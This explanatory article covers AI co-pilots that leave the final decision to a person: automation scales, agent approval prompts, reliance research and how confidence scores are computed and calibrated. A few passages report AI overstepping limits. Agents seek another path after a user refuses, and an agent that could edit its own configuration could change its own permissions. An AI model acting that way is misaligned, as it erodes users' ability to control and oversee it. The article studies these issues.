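# AI co-pilots with a human final decision: confidence display, editable suggestions, override and acceptance tracking

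## What a co-pilot is and how one suggestion passes through it

An AI co-pilot is a system that proposes an answer, a text or an action that takes effect only when a person adopts it. Co-pilots complete code for programmers, mark suspicious areas on scans for radiologists, and propose contract changes for lawyers. Each proposal is called a suggestion, and the person can accept, edit or reject it.

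The term "co-pilot" comes from aviation. As Sellen and Horvitz (2023) explain in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, a co-pilot has real skills, backs up the pilot and takes over tasks on request, but the pilot makes the critical decisions and answers for the flight. Sellen and Horvitz both worked at Microsoft, which sells AI products under the name Copilot. They concede that a human in charge does not always produce the better outcome, but the hierarchy makes clear who is accountable.

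### One suggestion from start to end

A shop owner uses a bookkeeping program that reads photographs of receipts. When she photographs an €84 receipt from a hardware store, the program extracts the date, the amount and the store's name, and suggests the cost category "repairs". Next to the category it shows "92%", a confidence score, which is a number or label giving the system's estimate of how likely its suggestion is to be right.

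She looks at the receipt and can accept the category with one tap. She can edit the suggestion, for instance by leaving €72 under "repairs" and splitting off €12 for light bulbs for her flat upstairs. Or she can override it and pick another category. The program then files the receipt as she decided and logs the suggestion, the score and her choice.

The log lets her accountant see later who decided what. The program can also use it to adjust its suggestions, so if she has moved three receipts from this store to "private", it may propose "private" for the fourth. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that "human in the loop" now covers jobs that used to be separate: the supervisor who prevents harm (from aviation), the person who authorises an action (from the debate over autonomous weapons), and the person whose feedback trains the model (from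 machine learning). Someone tapping "accept" may be doing all three at once. Mitchell and her colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training. If the shop owner taps "accept" without looking, the log records a wrong category as approved.

### Between informing and acting alone

Engineers had a scale for this kind of arrangement long before anyone spoke of AI co-pilots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the scale to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) turned it into a general framework for deciding what to automate and how much in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Cummings (2014) lists the ten levels in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, and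 they are paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person on request |
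| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

Co-pilots belong at levels 4 and 5. The bookkeeping program is at level 5 because it files the receipt only after the owner approves. At level 6, the program would file the receipt when the time ran out unless she objected. A product that accepts suggestions on the user's behalf after thirty seconds is therefore not a co-pilot, even if its maker calls it one.

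The 2000 model also applies the levels separately to each stage of the work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. These stages help distinguish a co-pilot from a tool that only informs. A dashboard that adds up the month's spending automates acquisition and analysis but leaves the choice and the action to the owner. One product can therefore run at several levels at once. The bookkeeping program needs the owner's confirmation before it assigns a category, but it reads the amount off the photograph without it. When she taps "repairs", she confirms only the category, and she may never notice that the program read the receipt's €84 as €34.

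Cummings reports that critics object to such scales because they divide the work between person and machine and neglect how the two can work together. Cummings defends the scales as a shared language for designers that nobody intended as rigid criteria. However, the scale includes approval and veto but not editing, which is how people handle many of a co-pilot's text suggestions.

### Approving an agent's actions

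An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents also ask people to approve things, but not every agent that does so is a co-pilot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It places copilot products at the operator level, where the user plans the work and the agent executes nothing of its own accord until the user approves. At the approver level, three levels higher, the agent plans and works alone, and turns to the user only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action that requires a sign-off.

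Both users click "approve", but they know very different amounts about the work. A permission prompt by itself is a level 5 suggestion on the older scale. The task as a whole runs at a much higher level, because the agent takes all the steps between prompts without asking.

What the human approves also differs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software developers, distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions. A developer can reread the code later, but a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Even careful review of that code therefore cannot replace approving actions while the agent works.

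*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which a setting with three levels controls how often the agent asks for confirmation. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them, which is a co-pilot in the strict sense. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation. At "approve", the default, it edits files freely inside the user's project folders but must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory or submits a job. The developers restricted writes this way because an agent that could edit its own configuration without asking could change its own permissions.

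Some tools offer even broader permissions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a whole session or longer. A user who grants permission for a session has approved actions that the agent has not yet proposed, so there is no suggestion to review for those actions. The shop owner's rejection of "repairs" is final, but agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. One practitioner who had refused several requests could no longer tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

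### Four outcomes

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the person follows or overrides it. Suppose the hardware store receipt is for paint and the program suggests "repairs". That is right if the paint was for the shop but wrong if it was for the owner's own kitchen, and nothing on the receipt shows which.

| | She adheres | She overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Paint for the shop (suggestion right) | Correct entry | Under-reliance: a business cost goes down as private |
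| Paint for her kitchen (suggestion wrong) | Over-reliance: a private cost enters the shop's books | She catches the error |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance is overriding a right one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) matches these terms to misuse and disuse, from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology in older work on automation. Rejecting a wrong suggestion guarantees a correct entry only when there are two categories, because only the right one is left. With twenty, the owner can reject "repairs" and still pick a wrong category.

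The labels describe only results, so they can misrepresent the owner's reasoning. If she would have chosen "repairs" anyway, her tap shows agreement but not reliance. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the person first decided alone and the system then disagreed. Under this stricter count, a person over-relies when they have the right answer, receive wrong advice and switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that judge reliance by the final decision alone and ten that use the stricter count. Two studies that each report a rate of over-reliance may therefore have measured different things. A product that shows its suggestion straight away has no first answer to record, so its log can only be used to judge reliance by the final decision.

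Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the output. The bias is a habit of mind, whereas over-reliance happens in a particular case and can have other causes. For example, an owner who studies the receipt, tries to remember which paint it was and gets it wrong has over-relied without being careless.

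*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the errors resulting from automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong instruction, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. The table above has no cell for omission errors. If the program does not warn the owner that she has photographed the same receipt twice, she has nothing to accept or reject, so nothing is logged.

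### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances permit.

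People's trust in a program often doesn't match how they use it. The shop owner may trust the program and still type the category herself because opening the suggestion takes longer. On the night before her tax deadline, she may accept forty suggestions from a program she has little faith in. Lee and See therefore use "overtrust" and "distrust" for attitudes that don't fit what the system can do, and "misuse" and "disuse" for the behaviour.

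Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do with the suggestions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, describes a twelve-item trust scale and a three-item short form. It argues that no trust score, high or low, can establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence about the system's performance and whether the person's action fits the risk. A vendor's report that most customers trust its product therefore doesn't show how many wrong suggestions those customers accept. Repeated approval doesn't prove trust either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

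### Where the design comes from

These problems first appeared in aviation. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what machines do better and what people do better. Sellen and Horvitz recount that after autopilots were introduced, accident investigators found that some pilots had accepted the system's output blindly or had failed to act because it had not alerted them. MYCIN, a medical decision aid developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics based on facts that a physician typed in, and left the prescription to the physician. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support.

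Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known account of what goes wrong in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Yet the plant installed the machine because it did the work better than the operator. Bainbridge called monitoring such a machine "an impossible task", because if it decides faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

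Monitoring also erodes the skill it requires. Knowledge of a process grows through use and feedback, and a person who only monitors gets little of either. Bainbridge feared that the operators of her day were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would not have. She extended the point to computer advice, the closest thing in her paper to a co-pilot, arguing that people who follow it get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves. Requiring operators to keep a log would not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as they can click an accept button without considering the suggestion.

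Only part of her argument applies to co-pilots. She worried about operators watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and cited research that even motivated people cannot keep that up for more than about half an hour. A co-pilot's user has a steady run of cases to answer. Her concern about loss of skill applies better, because someone who accepts drafts is not getting practice at writing them. One of her remedies also applies better. She wrote that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed they can follow, even where that is not the most efficient way.

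The current wave of co-pilots began with code completion. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which shows proposed code in grey ahead of the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Makers of office, medical and legal software adopted the pattern and often the name. Programmers have since moved towards agents. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used them and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. Developers who used to judge one completion at a time may now have to follow changes across many files and answer permission requests while the agent works.

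## When a human final decision improves the result

Three numbers determine whether a person's final decision improves on the AI's suggestions. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is right. The person keeps a share a of the right suggestions and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, where correcting means replacing the suggestion with the right answer. A final decision can be right because the person kept a right suggestion, which happens in a share pa of all cases, or because the person corrected a wrong one, which happens in a share (1 − p)c. So:

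accuracy of the pair = pa + (1 − p)c

Without the person, accuracy would be p. The pair therefore beats the AI alone only if:

(1 − p)c > p(1 − a)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects a wrong suggestion. The right side is the share in which the person replaces a correct one with a wrong one.

Suppose the shop owner's accountant reviews 1,000 suggested cost categories, of which 900 are right. If she keeps 95% of the right ones, she wrongly changes the other 45. Her review improves accuracy only if she corrects more than 45 of the 100 errors. If she corrects 60, accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%.

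Now suppose an update makes the program right 97% of the time. The accountant spoils 48 or 49 of the 970 right suggestions, and only 30 errors are left to correct. Even if she catches every one, accuracy drops from 97% to just over 95%.

Her skill is unchanged, but a better program gives her more right suggestions to spoil and fewer errors to correct. At her rate of keeping right suggestions, she can't raise accuracy once the program passes about 95.2%, even if she corrects every error. To raise accuracy, a reviewer who corrects half the errors must override fewer than about one in 65 right suggestions from a 97% accurate program, or about one in 200 at 99%. The errors that remain in a better program are probably also harder to spot, which would lower c.

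*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same condition in terms of overrides. In yes-or-no decisions, the person and AI together beat the AI alone only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. This sets a minimum for adherence. If the AI is right 90% of the time and people adhere to fewer than 80% of its suggestions, they override more than 20 in every 100. At most ten of those overrides can be correct, so the wrong ones must outnumber them. High adherence doesn't prove that people improve on the AI, since they may be accepting its errors too.

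In a small pilot, reviewers can appear to improve on an AI's decisions through luck alone. Suppose an AI gets seven of ten cases right, and a person accepts seven of its ten suggestions at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that the person's final decisions still have an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI's. If there are 100 cases, the AI gets 60% right and the person accepts 95% of its suggestions at random, the chance is about 31%.

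### What the experiments find on average

An accountant who is 95% accurate with a program that is 97% accurate on its own may still do far better than she would without it. Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, and synergy when they outperform the better of the two alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was the first large meta-analysis of this question, pooling the results of earlier studies. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results apply fairly directly to co-pilots. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier paper.

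Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Dividing by the spread puts accuracy, speed and quality scores on one scale, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
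| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

On average, AI helps people, but a person working with AI does worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 figure for synergy comes from only 171 effect sizes because most experiments had no AI-only condition. A company that only compares its staff with and without a co-pilot also lacks that condition, so it can't tell whether the final human decision improves the result.

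Whether the person or the AI is better at the task explains much of the variation. In the 2024 data, the pair beat both the person and the AI when the person was stronger (g = +0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier experiment, where the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the bird task. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that whoever is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the other.

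*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a well-known 2024 trial in which the AI outperformed physicians on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians scored a median of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%.

In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. This fits the earlier finding, because a strong AI can help a weaker person more, even if that person makes some of its answers worse. Augmentation and synergy were also both higher when the person and the AI handled different sub-tasks. The 2024 study had found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Co-pilots usually don't divide the work this way, because the AI makes a complete suggestion and the person judges all of it.

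Results also depended on the type of task. In the 2024 results, choosing among fixed options produced losses (g = −0.27). Creating open-ended content showed a gain (g = 0.19) that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. A co-pilot that drafts text may therefore be more likely to improve the result than one that picks a category.

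AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 analysis, following a plan the researchers registered in advance. The agents followed citations to 15,495 records, screened the abstracts, read the 2,403 papers that passed and extracted figures from the 420 that met the criteria. The pipeline reruns on a schedule, so the published averages will change. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 90% of a sample of screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It also checked the figures extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

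Vaccaro and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The experiments varied so widely that an average is a poor guide to any one product. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that 0.53 is too high. The synergy result comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The effects of moderators such as division of labour are associations and may reflect other features of the same experiments. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the tested models are older than those now in use.

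### Where the pair gains and loses

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) counted how often the doctor's first diagnosis, the AI's suggestion and the doctor's final diagnosis were right in seven clinical studies. Their counts can be used to calculate p, a and c for each study, and the value of c that the doctors needed to beat the AI.

| Task | AI right (p) | Right suggestions kept (a) | Errors corrected (c) | c needed |
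|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Heart traces | 70% | 83% | 29% | 40% |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 83% | 84% | 49% | 82% |
| Small bowel lesions | 81% | 90% | 39% | 42% |
| Spine X-rays | 78% | 89% | 86% | 39% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 90% | 63% | 41% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 95% | 42% | 15% |

In the last three studies, people and AI together did better than either alone. The knee radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the doctors assessing colorectal lesions, but they performed worse than the AI alone because they overrode a fifth of its correct suggestions.

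Counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that the main cause of the four failures was under-reliance on the AI. In the knee study, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis despite a right suggestion 238 times and gave up a right diagnosis for a wrong suggestion 21 times. The other three failures were similarly lopsided. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

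*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same stubbornness across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. In the seven clinical studies, the doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. A co-pilot that shows its suggestion straight away may instead lead people to accept wrong suggestions.

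### Automating the confident cases

A person doesn't have to decide every case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested ways of dividing cases between people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Its scores were adjusted so that about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true. Participants saw these scores and could search the web.

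In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5% of the time. Copying the AI every time would have scored 73.3%, but the gap between the two varied widely with the AI's confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, putting the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it.

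The researchers used these results to design policies, and tested them on new participants in a second stage.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person decides every case without the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| Person decides every case with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest with its assessment | 74.9% |

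Results were 2.6 points worse than under the best policy when a person had to decide every case, and 1.6 points worse when people were removed altogether. The best policy also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's assessment in the uncertain cases made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and very little came from having both work on the same case.

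Participants responded too little to the AI's ratings, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points of accuracy, while giving the AI's figure its proper weight would have added 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%, but this did little to lower the quality of their own information. The cause of under-response may differ among professionals. An earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident.

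Under selective automation, the AI's confident decisions take effect without human approval, so those cases fall outside the co-pilot arrangement. It also needs a confidence score that separates right suggestions from wrong ones, and such scores often do this poorly. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception by an AI or an unsafe plan. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. Always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy to 78%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human answers, and even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. However, they had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard for the AI, which leaves fewer cases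 that are safe to automate.

The cost of human time also affects when to involve a person. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests policies that learn to make this decision. The policies used people heavily and improved on the AI alone when the AI was right about 60% of the time and human input was free. They became more selective as human time grew more expensive.

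A suggestion is most likely to mislead in uncertain cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right but did not improve significantly when it was wrong, and they adopted 61% of its wrong suggestions. The AI's assessment added little in the fact-checking experiment, so a designer could reasonably withhold it from the person who gets the uncertain cases.

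### Conversation compared with one-way advice

Most of these experiments gave people a finished suggestion to accept or reject. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) studied conversations with an AI instead. It used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. It used a statistical model to estimate each person's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to work with an AI, adjusting for the difficulty of each question.

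People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Conversation with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by about 24 points. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39% alone but still raised it by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. Their ability to solve problems alone correlated only moderately (0.34) with their ability to solve them with AI, so the best solo performers were not always the best at working with AI.

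Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received one-way advice with explanations. Gains appeared only where the AI was right, and on every question it got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. This result is more relevant than the conversational one to a co-pilot that shows one suggestion and an accept button. In the conversational experiment, people always worked alone before they worked with the AI, although a check using a later solo round suggested that practice did not explain the gain. Riedl and Weidmann also use "synergy" more loosely than the meta-analyses do, to mean improvement over the person that comes from the joint work, so the 24 points are not comparable with the meta-analyses' −0.35.

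A quiz experiment did meet the stricter test. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams could draw on two AI answers and got 81.7% of the questions right, while the people alone got little more than a third. Choosing the better AI for each question with perfect hindsight would have scored about 75%. People who do poorly alone can therefore still contribute usefully, at least when they have more than one answer to compare.

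### Reasons that do not rest on average accuracy

Accountability is one common reason an organisation may want a human decision even where it lowers average accuracy. Berger and colleagues write that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility. That is a good reason to name someone who answers for the results, but it doesn't mean that this person must approve every case. The head of a radiology department can answer for a system that she chose and tested and can switch off. But an employee who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may be blamed for errors that nobody in that position would have caught.

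Where people must approve every decision, an organisation can improve on AI advice by having a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person decide when they disagree. In a simulation by Berger and colleagues, this arrangement was about 4.5 points more accurate than giving people advice, and a person still approved every outcome. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

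Rare but serious errors are a stronger argument for a human final decision, and the formula can include them. Suppose that letting a wrong suggestion through does L times as much harm as spoiling a right one. The person then reduces total harm if (1 − p)cL > p(1 − a). With the 97% program, a reviewer who keeps 95% of right suggestions and corrects half the errors lowers accuracy, but still reduces total harm if L is above about 3.2. A missed tumour could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

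This argument depends on people catching the costly errors, and a co-pilot can make them worse at it. Shi and colleagues compared people working alone with people given one of two kinds of AI help. On items that the AI got wrong, accuracy was about 36% without help and 21% or 22% with it. People without help recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans, while those with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the difference, but anyone who relies on reviewers to catch errors should take it seriously. The tie-breaking arrangement was also weaker on these cases. It was more accurate overall than people who received AI advice, but about 12 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong. An organisation that cares mainly about rare errors should therefore measure how many of them its reviewers catch, and give little weight to overall accuracy.

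People may also know facts that the system lacks. In a classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The shop owner has this kind of knowledge when she remembers that the paint was for her own kitchen. In the fact-checking experiment, participants could search the web and the AI could not, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. This helped when the AI's confidence was low. When it was high, they still did worse than the AI because they trusted what they had found too much. Extra information therefore justifies a human decision when it bears directly on the case and the person can recognise this. The advantage also disappears if the system gains access to the same facts, as GPT-4o would have with a search tool.

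Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered. This requires someone with the time and authority to reverse the decision after a complaint, which is a different job from approving suggestions beforehand. Prior approval may even weaken the remedy if the reviewer relies on the same score as the original decision-maker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. It recommends matching human involvement to the stakes and requiring individual approval only for decisions that exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people.

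Finally, legitimacy concerns whether the people affected accept the decision-maker's right to decide. Someone may reasonably want a human judge even if they know a machine makes fewer mistakes, however large the difference. But they want a person who actually considers the case. A reviewer who accepts almost every suggestion in a few seconds doesn't do that, and people who learned how the review worked might well stop accepting the reviewer's right to decide.

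## How a system computes its confidence

A program needs a usable confidence score to automate high-confidence cases or direct a reviewer to low-confidence ones. When the program uses a language model, the score usually comes from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, a stated confidence level or hedge in the answer, or the agreement between several answers to the same question.

### Token probabilities

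A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers return these probabilities with the answer, as natural logarithms. Raising e to the log probability gives the original probability, so a log probability of −0.105 means e^(−0.105), or about 90%.

The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up. Suppose the bookkeeping program suggests "repairs and maintenance", and the three tokens have log probabilities of −0.05, −0.02 and −0.30. The sum is −0.37, which gives 69%. Long answers score low this way simply because they have more tokens, so many systems average the logarithms first. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use this version:

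score = exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here the average is −0.123 and the score is 88%. Both calculations use the same model and answer, so someone would have to compare such scores with actual results before treating either 69% or 88% as the chance that the category is right.

These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But they measure how likely the model was to produce those particular words. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that different wordings of one answer split the probability between them. If the model gives "repairs" 50% and "maintenance" 40%, and the shop records both under one category, a score of 50% is far too low. A designer with a fixed list of categories can avoid this by giving each category a one-token code. Training on human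 feedback also distorts token probabilities, and one-token codes don't correct that distortion.

Builders often can't get a model's token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 candidate tokens per step. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Builders can rely on this method only with open-weight models, which they can download and run.

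### Asking for a number or a hedge

The builder can instead prompt the model to include a confidence score from 0 to 100 in its answer. This takes a few extra tokens and works with any model, including one whose internals the builder can't see.

It is less clear what the figure measures. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the figure is only more generated text, from a model that has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Hsiao cites research on open-weight models that suggests otherwise, because the stated figure contained information missing from the token probabilities. In practice, stated figures tend to cluster around a few round numbers, and they change with the wording of the request.

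Hsiao used this sensitivity to improve models' stated confidence. The models had to judge whether a text was faithful to its source, and the prompt warned them that they had been "consistently overconfident". The warning alone cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 3.6 percentage points in recent models. A fuller prompt, which also made the model argue both sides before answering, lowered older models' accuracy by 1.8 points but raised newer models' accuracy by 0.7. A builder who tunes a prompt on one model may therefore need to test it again on its successor.

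Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably". These read more naturally than a percentage, but the program needs a number to sort or filter suggestions. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human ratings to convert such wording into numbers with almost no computation. The ratings are imprecise. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

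### Sampling several answers

A program can ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens, and group the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. If eight of the ten amount to "repairs", the score is 80%. This method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed models. However, the program has to generate ten answers instead of one and then group them, so the owner may have to wait.

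Agreement measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. For the paint receipt, the model may answer "repairs" ten times out of ten because that is the more likely reading, even if four in ten such receipts are private.

More computation wouldn't reveal what the paint was for, because that isn't on the receipt. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge, which a search or more training could fill. The paper recommends that the system withhold its answer when the input is ambiguous. A bookkeeping program could then ask the owner.

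All these methods work best on short answers. A drafted contract clause can be partly right, and a lawyer could word an equally good one in many ways, so a single score for the whole draft means little. A system can instead split the draft into separate factual claims and score each one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard confidence in open-ended text as an unsolved problem because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as confidence or a correct answer.

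### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the share of suggestions that prove right. Of all the suggestions scored 80%, 80% should be right. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the suggestions into groups with similar scores, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all suggestions:

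expected calibration error = Σ (share of suggestions in group) × |accuracy − average score|

Suppose the accountant checks 100 of the program's suggestions.

| Score | Suggestions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.00 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.06. All of it comes from overconfidence in the top group, which the owner is least likely to check.

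The figure depends on the number of cases and how the analyst groups them. If 51 of 60 suggestions with a 95% confidence score are correct, the true accuracy of suggestions with that score could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%. A builder needs hundreds of checked cases to estimate it precisely.

### Discrimination

In the example, 79 of the 100 suggestions were right. If the program had scored every suggestion 79%, its calibration error would have been zero, but the scores would have been useless for choosing which receipts to check. If the accountant had time for only 40, she would have had to pick them at random and could have expected to find about eight of the 21 errors. With the original, worse-calibrated scores, she could have checked the 40 receipts scored 70% and found 12.

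This second quality, discrimination, is how well scores separate right suggestions from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right suggestion scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The constant score gets 0.5 and the original scores get 0.61.

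Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it ignores the actual confidence values. For a co-pilot, which measure is more useful depends on how the confidence is used. An accountant who wants to check the doubtful receipts first needs only the right order, but a rule that files everything above 95% without review works only if the confidence values are accurate.

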